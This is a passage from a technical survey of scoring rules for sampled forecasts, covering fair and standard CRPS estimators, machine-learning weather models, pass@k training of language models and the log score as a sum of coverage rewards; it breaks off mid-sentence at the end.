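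The distances can also be raised to a power. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* notes that the energy score is strictly proper for any exponent above 0 and below 2. At exactly 2, the expected squared distance to the outcome is the variance of q plus ‖μ − y‖², where μ is the mean of q. The second term of the score subtracts the variance, leaving only ‖μ − y‖², so any distribution with the right mean does equally well. The paper trained small models with six exponents and evaluated them with its sample-based Brier score, where higher is better. The Brier score was 4.70 at exponent 1 and between 4.30 and 4.46 at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, but fell to 0 at exponent 2. Training failed at 0.75, although the energy score is strictly proper there, which the paper attributes to exploding gradients.

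All of these are kernel scores. Let κ(a, b) be any symmetric measure of how similar a and b are, and let the reward, to be maximised, be

E κ(X, y) − ½ E κ(X, X′)

With finitely many outcomes, expanding the expected reward shows how much a forecaster with belief p loses by sampling from q:

½ Σ_i Σ_j (p_i − q_i) κ(i, j) (p_j − q_j)

The reward is therefore proper if this sum is never negative, and strictly proper if it is positive whenever q differs from p. For continuous outcomes, integrals replace the sums. If κ is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, the sum is half the squared distance between p and q, which gives the quadratic score. If κ(a, b) = −|a − b|, the reward is minus the CRPS.

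Some plausible similarity measures do not meet this condition. One example is κ(a, b) = −(a − b)⁴, with a forecaster who believes that the outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Sampling honestly from that belief has an expected reward of −4, while always producing 0, which the forecaster knows to be wrong, has an expected reward of −1. A designer who builds a reward from their own similarity measure therefore has to check the condition first.

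### Dividing by M² or by M(M − 1)

In practice the expectations have to be estimated from an ensemble of M members x_1, …, x_M. Two formulas are in use, both losses:

standard: (1/M) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

fair: (1/M) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} |x_i − x_j|

The standard and fair formulas have the same double sum, because a member is at distance zero from itself, and differ only in the divisor. The standard formula divides by all M² comparisons, including the M comparisons of a member with itself, so on average its estimate of the spread is (M − 1)/M of the true value. For example, with members at 18 and 22 degrees and an outcome of 19, the mean distance to the outcome is 2. The standard formula subtracts 1 for spread, and the fair formula subtracts 2.

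The standard formula comes from treating the ensemble's frequencies as a stated distribution and putting them into the threshold form of the CRPS. It therefore has the same flaw as scoring raw frequencies with the quadratic score. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* notes that the formula is biased for finite ensembles and rewards overconfidence.

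The effect is large in small ensembles. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation s. Its expected loss is

√(2/π) · [√(1 + s²) − g·s/√2]

where g is 1 for the fair formula and (M − 1)/M for the standard one. The table gives the expected losses for two members.

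| Standard deviation of samples | Standard formula | Fair formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the mean) | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 0.38 | 0.746 | 0.640 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.846 | 0.564 |
| 1.5 | 1.015 | 0.592 |

Under the standard formula, a forecaster with two ensemble members scores best by drawing them with a standard deviation of 0.38, and even using the mean for both members scores better than honest sampling. The best standard deviation rises to 0.79 with eight members and 0.96 with fifty.

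### Ferro's definition and the lone wrong member

Ferro (2014) defines a fair score as one that rewards ensemble members that behave like draws from the distribution of the observations. Under this definition, a score that is fair for independent members can be unfair for dependent ones.

For independent members and yes/no events, the definition leads to an exact condition on the score. Let L(i, yes) and L(i, no) be the losses when i of the M members say "yes" and the event does or does not happen. If the forecaster raises q slightly, its expected loss changes in proportion to the average effect of switching one member from "no" to "yes" while the other M − 1 remain random. For honesty to be optimal, this effect must be zero at q = p, whatever p is. Both sides of that equation are polynomials in p, and matching them term by term gives, for every i from 0 to M,

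(M − i) · [L(i + 1, no) − L(i, no)] = i · [L(i − 1, yes) − L(i, yes)]

The first bracket is the penalty added by one more "yes" when the event does not happen, and the second is the penalty removed by one more "yes" when it does. When i is 0 or M, the bracket that refers to an impossible count is multiplied by zero. A score that meets the condition is fair if the brackets are never negative. Honest sampling is the only optimal strategy if the brackets are also positive for some i between 1 and M − 1. With one member there is no such i, which is the same impossibility found earlier for one draw.

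Setting i = 0 gives L(1, no) = L(0, no), and setting i = M gives L(M − 1, yes) = L(M, yes). The loss with one wrong member must therefore equal the loss with none, whether or not the event occurs. This is true of every fair score for independent members, including the corrected quadratic loss, which is the share of pairs in which both members are wrong.

The same property causes trouble when engineers train a model on the fair CRPS. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) describes it as a degeneracy, because when all members but one equal the observation, the score does not constrain the last one. If that member is at distance d, the first term of the formula and the spread term are both d/M, so the loss is zero. For example, nine members at the observed 20 degrees and a tenth at 60 get the same score as ten members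 at 20.

The score is still proper. If the outcome is certain and a model produces a value at distance d with probability δ, its expected fair loss is δ²d, which is positive. But this loss is tiny when δ is small (0.0001d at δ = 0.01), and a training step in which only one member strays does nothing to correct the error. No other fair score could avoid the problem, because a forecast that allows only two temperatures is equivalent to a yes/no forecast, so the condition above applies to numerical scores too.

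### The almost fair score

*AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which presents a machine-learning weather model, introduced a compromise called the almost fair CRPS. It mixes the two formulas with a weight α between 0 and 1:

almost fair = α · fair + (1 − α) · standard

This amounts to multiplying the spread term of the fair formula by 1 − ε, where ε = (1 − α)/M. When all members but one equal the observation, the loss is now (1 − α)d/M² instead of zero, so moving the stray member closer to the observation lowers the loss. The effect is small, because with eight members and α = 0.95, the value used by Lang and colleagues, the loss is less than a thousandth of d.

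The price is that honest sampling is no longer optimal. On average, the mixture adds (ε/2) E|X − X′| to the fair loss, which is a small charge for spread. In the normal example the best standard deviation follows from setting g = 1 − ε:

| Members | Standard | Almost fair, α = 0.95 | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.952 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.788 | 0.988 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 1 |

The mixture is thus improper, but the incentive to narrow the forecast is only about 5% with two members and 1% with eight. That is acceptable for training a weather model, where other errors in the spread are probably larger. It would be harder to defend using the mixture to pay a forecaster who can work out the optimum.

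### Weather models trained and judged on these scores

*AIFS-CRPS* presents a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that can produce as many different ensemble members as its users have the computing power to run. In medium-range forecasts, it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. In subseasonal forecasts, which look further ahead, it also did so before calibration. The two performed about equally when the comparison used departures from normal conditions, which removes the effect of each model's systematic biases.

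That model adds up CRPS values over the grid, so its training loss has the weakness shown in the two-town example. To test whether this matters, Lang and colleagues trained three versions of the model at a resolution of about one degree on reanalysis data (reconstructions of past weather) from 1979 to 2020, and compared their eight-member forecasts for 2022. One version used the almost fair CRPS at each grid point, and another used the fair energy score of the whole global field. The third used an energy score for each point together with its neighbours, plus the global energy score with a weight of 0.1. They added the global score because the local score alone may not be strictly proper, since two distributions can agree in every neighbourhood but differ in how distant places vary together.

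Forecast skill was broadly similar. Differences were small outside the tropics, while in the tropics the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the global version somewhat worse. A score with a stronger guarantee did not produce a better model on the usual measures, which mostly assess forecasts at one point at a time. In a second set of twelve experiments, the researchers examined how the forecasts distribute variation between large and small weather patterns. Every loss that took account of spatial scale made the fields more realistic.

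In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) also address this weakness but keep the CRPS. One version of their model, ATLAS, trains on two samples per step, using twice the two-draw loss L. They add a second loss of the same form, computed on the strengths of the wave patterns that make up each field. They report that this second loss stabilises training without the almost fair mixture.

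The test covered 28 start dates in 2020 and used 56 members per forecast, scored with the fair CRPS. The CRPS-trained version was worse than Google DeepMind's GenCast during the first two days and better at around eight to ten days. It was also much faster, taking 3.3 seconds on one processor to advance a forecast by six hours, while GenCast took about 140 seconds to advance twelve. But its ensembles remained too narrow for their errors compared with the other approaches. The training loss is computed over only one six-hour step, and a fifteen-day forecast takes sixty steps, so a fair loss on each step does not guarantee the right spread at the end.

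*GenCast* trains its model to remove noise from data, not on the CRPS, but evaluates forecasts with the standard CRPS formula. It does not use the fair formula because that formula estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble. GenCast's ensemble members start from a limited set of precomputed estimates of the current weather, which come from a physics-based ensemble. A much larger GenCast ensemble would have to reuse these starting points, which the fair formula does not account for. Like GenCast's plain Brier score, the standard formula is suitable for judging a forecast as issued, but not for rewarding honest sampling.

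The choice of formula probably made little difference to the main comparison, because GenCast and the ECMWF ensemble had 50 members each, and at that size the standard formula shrinks the spread term by only 2%. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

### Language as a sequence of vectors

The model in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* generates vectors that each stand for several tokens. A separate autoencoder compresses four tokens into 128 numbers and recovers them with more than 99.9% accuracy. The model then learns to generate the next vector, with the energy score as its training loss.

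The autoencoder represents the correct four tokens as a narrow distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, and the loss compares the model's eight samples with 100 draws from this distribution. The loss is the fair version of the score because its spread term divides by 8 × 7. Drawing more than two samples should therefore only reduce the noise. In small test models, the sample-based Brier score was 4.37 with two samples, 4.70 with eight and 4.72 with twelve. Training with twelve samples took 13% more compute than training with eight.

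Energy scores can't be compared across models because their size depends on the vectors a particular autoencoder produces. The paper therefore evaluates models by converting the samples back into tokens and applying the two-draw quadratic reward to exact matches. A continuous model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, close to the 6.05 of an ordinary model with 281 million, and needed 44% less computation to train. The largest continuous model, with 1.82 billion parameters, scored 8.53, against 8.98 for an ordinary model with 849 million, and needed 13% less computation to train.

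The match-based score falls quickly as the runs of tokens get longer. In one of the small test models, the average quadratic reward (times 100) was 21.81 for single tokens and 1.25 for runs of four.

### Checking the coverage of many regions

Training on a strictly proper score may stop before the model reaches the true distribution. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* that this often leaves models overconfident. In a simple normal example, they found that the energy score changes little with the model's spread while the model's mean is still wrong, so noisy training steps are less likely to correct the spread. Their alternative directly checks coverage, meaning how often a region contains the truth rather than how often one of k guesses matches it.

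The setting is a model that reconstructs a signal, such as a medical image, from an indirect measurement. A rule assigns a reference point to each measurement. Around that point, draw a ball just large enough to reach the true signal, and record the share of the model's samples that fall inside. If the model samples from the true distribution, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases. For a rule r, let F_r(a) be the fraction of cases in which the share is at most a. The loss, to be minimised, is the average over many rules of

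∫ (F_r(a) − a)² da, with a running from 0 to 1

A single rule for choosing the reference point is not enough. If the point is the same for every measurement, a model that ignores the measurement and samples from the overall distribution of signals passes the test. If the point depends on the measurement, errors can still cancel. In the paper's example, two measurements are equally likely, and the model is too wide for one and too narrow for the other. The value of F_r at one half is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the average is 0.5, as it would be for a correct model. A second rule with different reference points gives 0.6 and 0.4, which also average 0.5. But a rule that uses the first set of points for the first measurement and the second set for the second gives (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 instead of 0.5, so it detects the error.

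The theorem places two conditions on the collection of rules. First, for every measurement, the reference points must come arbitrarily close to every possible signal. Second, for any two rules in the collection, it must also include every rule that uses one of them on one side of a flat boundary in the space of measurements and the other on the other side. If these conditions hold, and the true and model distributions have continuous densities that are positive everywhere on the space of signals, then the loss is zero only when the two distributions agree for almost every measurement.

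This identifies the true distribution, as a strictly proper score does, but the loss is not a scoring rule. It squares a frequency computed over many cases, so it cannot be written as an average of per-case scores or used to pay a forecaster for a single question. Squaring also reintroduces a familiar bias. With N cases, the simple estimate includes comparisons of each case with itself, which make it too high on average by an amount of order 1/N. Remy and colleagues derive an unbiased version that omits these comparisons, but use the simple one in their experiments. They also replace the yes/no count of samples inside the ball with a smooth approximation so that the model can be trained on it. The theorem applies to the exact loss, not to this approximation.

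They added the coverage loss to the ordinary training of image models for three problems and compared it with adding the energy score or a CRPS for each pixel. They also used an independent calibration measure, for which two thirds is ideal and lower values indicate overconfidence. The original models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. On a scattering problem, the coverage loss raised the score to 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the energy score and 0.57 for the CRPS. On a fluid-flow problem, all three methods reached the calibrated range, but only the two proper scores also improved the average reconstruction.

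Magnetic resonance imaging gave the least clear result. The coverage loss was the only method to reach the calibrated range, but the energy score had the smaller error in measured coverage. The improvement also depended on the number of sampling steps. Training used a 20-step sampler, and with 100 or 500 steps the model's calibration was worse than that of a model trained without the coverage loss. Remy and colleagues suggest that the model had partly learned to compensate for the errors of the short sampler.

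## Rewarding a match within k independent samples

A group of samples can also be rewarded for its best member alone. The mechanism draws k answers independently and gives a reward of 1 if at least one matches the outcome, and 0 otherwise. Language-model researchers call the average of this reward pass@k. They use it to test models on problems with checkable answers and, more recently, to train them. As a reward for forecasts, it is strictly proper only for yes/no events with k = 2. With any other k, or with more than two outcomes, forecasters with some beliefs can expect a higher reward by sampling from a distribution that differs from their belief.

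### The measure and its estimator

Pass@k became popular in code generation. A model writes k programs for the same task, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes automatic tests. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, credit Mark Chen and colleagues with the measure's standard estimator and with championing the measure in their 2021 paper on language models trained on code. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

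The obvious way to estimate this is to put the observed share of successes into the formula. If 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5, the result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But (1 − s)^k bends upwards as a function of s, so noise in the observed share raises its average, and the estimate of pass@k is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this by looking at every group of k attempts that could be picked from the n available. If c attempts succeeded, the estimate is

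1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of groups without a single success. In the example it is 21/252, so the estimate is about 0.92. Averaging over all the groups reduces the noise without changing the expectation, just as averaging over all pairs does for the two-draw reward.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k. This agrees with the polynomial theorem of Frongillo and colleagues, since (1 − s)^k has degree k and so needs k draws. At k = 2, the estimate is one minus the share of pairs in which both draws are wrong. That share is the corrected quadratic loss for yes/no events.

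More attempts per task reduce only part of the uncertainty in a published pass@k. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) distinguish the noise in repeated attempts at one task from the variation between tasks. The uncertainty caused by variation between tasks shrinks only with a larger sample of tasks.

### A fixed answer and an uncertain outcome

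As with the reward for a single match, a task with one fixed right answer y creates no incentive problem. The expected reward is 1 − (1 − q_y)^k, which rises with q_y for every k. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) likewise prove in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that, for a single problem, a change that raises pass@k for one value of k raises it for all of them.

A forecast question has an uncertain outcome, and the expected reward averages over what might happen:

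V(q; p) = 1 − Σ_i p_i (1 − q_i)^k

The best q now depends on k, which is where the incentive problem begins.

A language model can be in the forecaster's position even in mathematics, where answers are fixed, because it may be unable to work them out. Chen, Raventós and colleagues let p_i be the chance, over many problems, that the answer a model ranks i-th is correct. Their formula for pass@k is then the same as V.

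### The best sampling distribution

Raising q_i increases the expected reward at the rate k p_i (1 − q_i)^(k−1). If two outcomes with positive probability under q had different rates, the forecaster could gain by moving probability from the one with the lower rate to the one with the higher rate. So at the best q, this rate is the same for every outcome with positive probability under q. An outcome gets zero probability if its rate is no higher than this common value even at q_i = 0.

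For k of 2 or more, solving this condition for m sampled outcomes gives

q_i = 1 − (m − 1) a_i / Σ_j a_j, with a_i = p_i^(−1/(k−1))

where the sum runs over the sampled outcomes. If the formula gives the least probable outcome a negative value, the forecaster drops that outcome and applies the formula to the rest. The table shows the result for p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the expected rewards for honest and for optimal sampling.

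| k | Best q | Reward for honest sampling | Reward for best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.380 | 0.500 |
| 2 | (0.613, 0.355, 0.032) | 0.600 | 0.613 |
| 3 | (0.483, 0.333, 0.183) | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| 10 | (0.368, 0.331, 0.300) | 0.970 | 0.984 |

With one sample, the forecaster always names the most likely outcome. With two, it still samples the likelier outcomes too often and almost ignores the third. With three, it happens to sample at close to the probabilities it believes, and with ten, it samples the three outcomes almost equally often. As k grows further, the best q approaches one third for each outcome.

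A more probable outcome never gets a smaller share of the samples. Chen, Raventós and colleagues also prove this, and call such a model approximately well calibrated. This property is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense. The last row of the table has it, even though the most probable outcome occurs 50% of the time and makes up only 37% of the samples.

They also derive upper and lower bounds on the share of the top answer, both of which fall as k grows. The upper bound is slightly too low because its proof assumes the top share is largest when the remaining answers are equally likely. For a fixed top probability, the share is smallest then, if the forecaster samples them all. For the belief in the table and ten samples, the bound is 0.367 and the true optimum is 0.368. The exact formula still supports their conclusion, because the top share falls with k.

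### Yes/no events

With two outcomes the condition becomes p(1 − q)^(k−1) = (1 − p)q^(k−1), where p is the belief in "yes" and q the probability of sampling it. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / (k − 1)

The left side is the log-odds of the samples. The best log-odds are thus the true log-odds divided by k − 1.

| Belief | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
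|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.506 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.512 |

At k = 2 the divisor is 1, so forecasters do best by sampling from their true beliefs. The expected reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not, which is one minus the squared-error Brier loss. From k = 3 upwards, the optimal q moves away from the forecaster's true probability towards one half. A forecaster who is 90% sure of rain and has ten samples does best to give each sample only a 56% chance of rain.

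The good behaviour of k = 2 does not extend to three outcomes. The strictly proper two-draw reward equals the pass@2 reward minus 1 whenever both draws give the same wrong answer:

1[x_1 = y] + 1[x_2 = y] − 1[x_1 = x_2] = pass@2 reward − 1[x_1 = x_2 ≠ y]

In a yes/no question, two wrong draws always agree, so the extra term only rescales the reward. With more outcomes, two wrong draws can differ, but pass@2 gives the same reward whether they do or not. For three horses with winning chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, pass@2 therefore leads to sampling probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

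Someone who knows k could try to undo the distortion in a yes/no forecast by multiplying the log-odds of the samples by k − 1. This correction works only if the forecaster has found the exact optimum. It also needs many samples. At k = 10, beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 lead to sampling probabilities of 0.538 and 0.561, and it takes about 2,000 draws for that gap to reach two standard errors.

### Why the samples turn from too sharp to too flat

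Suppose the forecaster starts from honest sampling. Adding a little probability to an outcome raises the expected reward at a rate of k p(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance that the outcome occurs and (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 samples all miss it. This rate rises until p = 1/k and then falls, so the forecaster gains by moving probability towards outcomes with p near 1/k.

If every outcome is less probable than 1/k, the likelier ones are nearer the peak and the forecaster overstates their probabilities. If every outcome is more probable than 1/k, the forecaster moves probability to the rarer ones, because the likelier ones are nearly certain to appear among k samples anyway. *RSPO* (2025), which presents a training method for pass@k, similarly argues that further improving a model that answers correctly half the time is redundant, because ten attempts would all fail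 less than once in a thousand times.

When k is 3, the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has probabilities on both sides of the peak. The values of p(1 − p)² are 0.125, 0.147 and 0.128, but honesty is optimal only if they are equal. The best report therefore moves probability to the middle outcome from both of the others. A curve with a single peak takes any value at most twice, so a belief with three different probabilities can never satisfy the condition. No value of k makes the reward proper when there are three or more outcomes.

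A given k can also distort different questions in opposite directions. Five samples flatten a yes/no forecast considerably. But suppose one outcome has probability 0.1 and ninety others have 0.01 each. With five samples, the forecaster should name the favourite 44% of the time. The favourite's share falls to about its honest 10% at k = 25, and to 3% at k = 100. No single k would therefore suit a mixed set of questions. (Averaging the reward over several values of k is a different objective, with a different optimum.)

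### How much of the reward comes from rare successes

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to pass@k as a measure of what models can solve. They define Cover@τ as the fraction of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ on a single attempt. They prove that

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

In the proof, 1 − (1 − s)^k is written as the integral of its slope from 0 to s and then averaged over problems. The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) integrate to 1, so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. All thresholds have equal weight at k = 1, but at k = 10 those below 0.1 have 65% of the weight.

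In their example, one model solves each problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5. Pass@k can also reward guessing. On a set of probability exercises whose test answers took only 30 values, an untrained base model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts. Someone guessing uniformly at random among those 30 values would succeed within 100 attempts about 97% of the time.

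Under these weights, a forecaster earns most of the reward for an outcome from the first small share of samples placed on it. With k = 10, putting 10% of the samples on the outcome that occurs earns 0.65, and putting 30% on it earns 0.97. The forecaster therefore benefits from giving every plausible outcome a modest share, and gains little more by showing which outcomes are more likely.

### Training language models on pass@k

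Reinforcement learning generates several attempts at each problem and adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues were the first to use reinforcement learning to optimise pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability s, changing the objective from pass@1 to pass@k multiplies that problem's adjustment by k(1 − s)^(k−1), which shifts weight towards problems the model rarely solves. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives a version that gives a problem no weight when fewer than k − 1 of its sampled answers are wrong.

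Walder and Karkhanis sampled 16 attempts per problem and trained the open models Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B on mathematics, programming and an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on written puzzles. Chen, Raventós and colleagues instead used supervised training, in which a model learns from worked solutions. They replaced the usual loss, −log q_y, with −log(1 − (1 − q_y)^k). The table compares success rates, in per cent, after ordinary training and after training for several attempts.

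| Source | Model and task | One attempt: ordinary → pass@k training | Several attempts: ordinary → pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 → 20.7 | 42.6 → 48.4 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 → 63.6 | 72.8 → 79.3 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 12.9 → 17.9 | 21.3 → 29.8 |
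| Chen, Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 45.2 → 44.5 | 56.0 → 57.4 |
| Chen, Raventós and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 9.9 → 7.8 | 60.9 → 64.3 |

(Walder and Karkhanis trained for k = 8 and tested with 16 attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues used 64 for both.)

Success within several attempts rose in every row. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.8 points in four rows and rose in the other two, where the model's accuracy was very low to begin with. Ordinary training stalled on ARC-AGI-1, where Gemma2-9B found a correct solution at least once for only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% under pass@8 training. A model can't learn from puzzles it never solves, so wider exploration also improved single-attempt accuracy.

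A model can also be trained on the two objectives in turn. Chen, Qin and colleagues followed pass@k training with ordinary training, and the smaller Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy reached 30.8%. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. It did better with several attempts than a model trained only for single attempts, and no worse with one.

Training for pass@k can lower single-attempt accuracy even though the two objectives agree on every individual problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to parameters that all problems share. An adjustment that helps with a hard problem can make the model worse at easy ones, and pass@k gives the hard problems much more weight. In five training runs with k = 8, a small mathematics model's pass@8 on 500 held-out problems rose from 83.8% to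 85.5%, while its pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The directions of steepest improvement for the two measures agreed slightly at the start and increasingly diverged during training.

On a forecast question, single-attempt accuracy would fall even without interference. If an event has a 0.9 chance, always predicting it gives a single-attempt accuracy of 0.90, but the optimum for pass@8 is to predict it 58% of the time, which gives 0.56. Even a model with unlimited capacity, able to treat each question separately, would lose this accuracy.

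Pass@k training makes samples more varied. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell to a low level under ordinary training but stayed fairly high under pass@k training. The model also gave more varied wrong answers when it was unsure. Randomly rewarding some wrong answers lacked this benefit and lowered accuracy, so tolerating mistakes does not by itself explain the improvement. Walder and Karkhanis also report higher entropy for larger k.

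A model can give more varied answers without being better calibrated. Chen, Raventós and colleagues come closest to measuring calibration, by comparing the probability of a model's top answer with how often that answer is right. They trained Llama-3-8B on the ordinary loss to answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Over four passes through the training data, its pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but its pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. By the end, the model gave many answers with high confidence, but only a small fraction of them were correct. Training it instead to find a correct answer within 256 attempts made it much less confident.

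The ordinary loss here is the log score, which is best when the model reports the true probabilities, so the score itself does not reward overconfidence. The more likely cause is that repeated passes over a fixed set of solved problems let the model learn those particular answers. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes the pass@k objective as a natural regulariser, meaning that the objective itself limits such overconfidence. But an objective can reduce overconfidence and still have an optimum that differs from the true distribution. Even at k = 2, the modified log loss for a yes/no event with a true chance of 0.9 is lowest when the model gives the event a probability of 0.78.

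### When a checker picks the answer

The case for pass@k is that many users never have to deal with the failed attempts, which waste only computing time. A programmer can run tests on ten programs and keep one that passes, and a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs automatically. Chen, Raventós and colleagues assume a perfect checker of this kind. They trained five versions of a theorem-proving model with different amounts of exploration at each step of a proof. Together, the five versions proved 43.6% of a set of test theorems, compared with 39.5% for an ordinarily trained model given the same total number of attempts.

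With such a checker, honest sampling would be the wrong aim. Suppose a user has ten attempts and two candidate answers, with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling in those proportions misses the correct answer 3.5% of the time, while the best distribution for pass@10 misses it about 0.05% of the time. The user doesn't learn how likely each candidate was, but doesn't need to.

Barakat and colleagues point out that many real systems have no reliable checker for some requests, or no time for several attempts, and so need a good first answer. Milletarì and Kundu also treat single-attempt success as central for users, and compare pass@k with a stricter measure, pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. Pass^k would not reward honest forecasts either, because its expected value, Σ_i p_i q_i^k, is highest when the forecaster always names the most probable outcome.

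Ten samples of tomorrow's weather, six wet and four dry, are certain to include what will happen, but no checker can identify the correct ones today. Someone deciding whether to hold an event outdoors has only the frequencies to go on, and would infer a 60% chance of rain. If the forecaster was rewarded for pass@10, its actual belief may be above 90%.

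## Combining coverage over many values of k

With three or more possible outcomes, coverage within k is not a proper reward for any single k. Small values of k tend to favour samples that are too sharp, and large values favour samples that are too even. Adding up the rewards for many values of k can cancel these errors, but it does so for every belief only if each k has a weight proportional to 1/k, in which case the total is the log score.

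### The log score as a sum of failures

The chance that k independent draws all miss the outcome y is (1 − q_y)^k. These chances are linked to the logarithm by the geometric series, which for any q above 0 and up to 1 gives

1/q = 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …

Integrating both sides from q to 1 gives

−log q = (1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …

The Poisson reward used the same series. In terms of coverage, the log score is a penalty of 1/k for failing to match the outcome in k draws, summed over every k from 1 upwards. As a reward, it is the sum of (pass@k − 1)/k. Without subtracting 1, the sum would be infinite for any forecaster that gave the outcome some chance, because the weights 1/k add up to infinity.

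The series also shows directly why the combined reward is proper. Raising q_i increases the expected reward at the rate

p_i [1 + (1 − q_i) + (1 − q_i)² + …] = p_i / q_i

and these rates are equal for all outcomes only if q = p. Take the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) again, with honest sampling. The first nine terms contribute 0.998, 0.960 and 0.866 to the rates of the three outcomes, so on their own they favour moving probability to the likeliest. The remaining terms contribute 0.002, 0.040 and 0.134, which favours the rarest. Each outcome's total is exactly 1.

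Large values of k matter mainly for rare outcomes. The first two terms make up 90% of the log penalty when q_y is 0.5, but even the first ten make up only 61% when q_y is 0.01.

### Why the weights must be 1/k

Every mixture of coverage rewards is local, meaning that it depends on the report only through q_y, the probability of the outcome that occurred. By Bernardo's theorem, the log score is essentially the only local proper score when there are more than two outcomes (*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, 2011). *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the general form as A log q_y + B(y). The designer can therefore choose only the scale A and a constant B(y) for each outcome, and the constants don't affect the forecaster's choice.

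A short argument proves this for smooth scores. Let the reward for outcome i be f_i(q_i), so the expected reward is Σ_i p_i f_i(q_i). If honesty is optimal, the forecaster cannot gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so p_i f_i′(p_i) must be the same for every outcome. If we hold p_1 fixed and shift belief between outcomes 2 and 3, p_1 f_1′(p_1) stays the same, so p_2 f_2′(p_2) must too, even though p_2 changes. Therefore x f_2′(x) equals some constant A for every x, and the other outcomes must have the same constant. Each f_i then has slope A/x, so f_i(x) is A log x plus a constant. Strict properness requires A to be positive.

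For a mixture of coverage rewards with weights w_k, the slope is the sum of k w_k (1 − x)^(k−1). By the theorem, this must equal A/x, which is A times the sum of (1 − x)^(k−1). Two power series agree over an interval only if all their coefficients agree, so every k must have weight w_k = A/k. Averaging pass@k over a finite set of k, such as 1 to 10, leaves out some values and is therefore improper for three or more outcomes, whatever the weights.

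Yes/no questions are an exception because there is no third outcome to move probability to or from. If both answers have the same reward function, honesty requires only that p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p). Pass@2 meets this condition on its own, since both sides equal 2p(1 − p). Other mixtures may meet it at one belief but not at others. For example, combining pass@1 and pass@3 makes honesty optimal at a belief of 0.7 if pass@1 has 0.63 times the weight of pass@3, but at a belief of 0.9 the ratio would have to be 0.27.

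The theorem also assumes that the score uses no other part of the report. The two-draw reward avoids this restriction because it counts collisions, which depend on all of q. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that weakening this locality requirement allows other proper scores.

### Stopping at the first match

Testing infinitely many values of k takes only one sequence of draws. Draw from q until a sample matches y, and let K be the number of draws this takes. The loss, to be minimised, is

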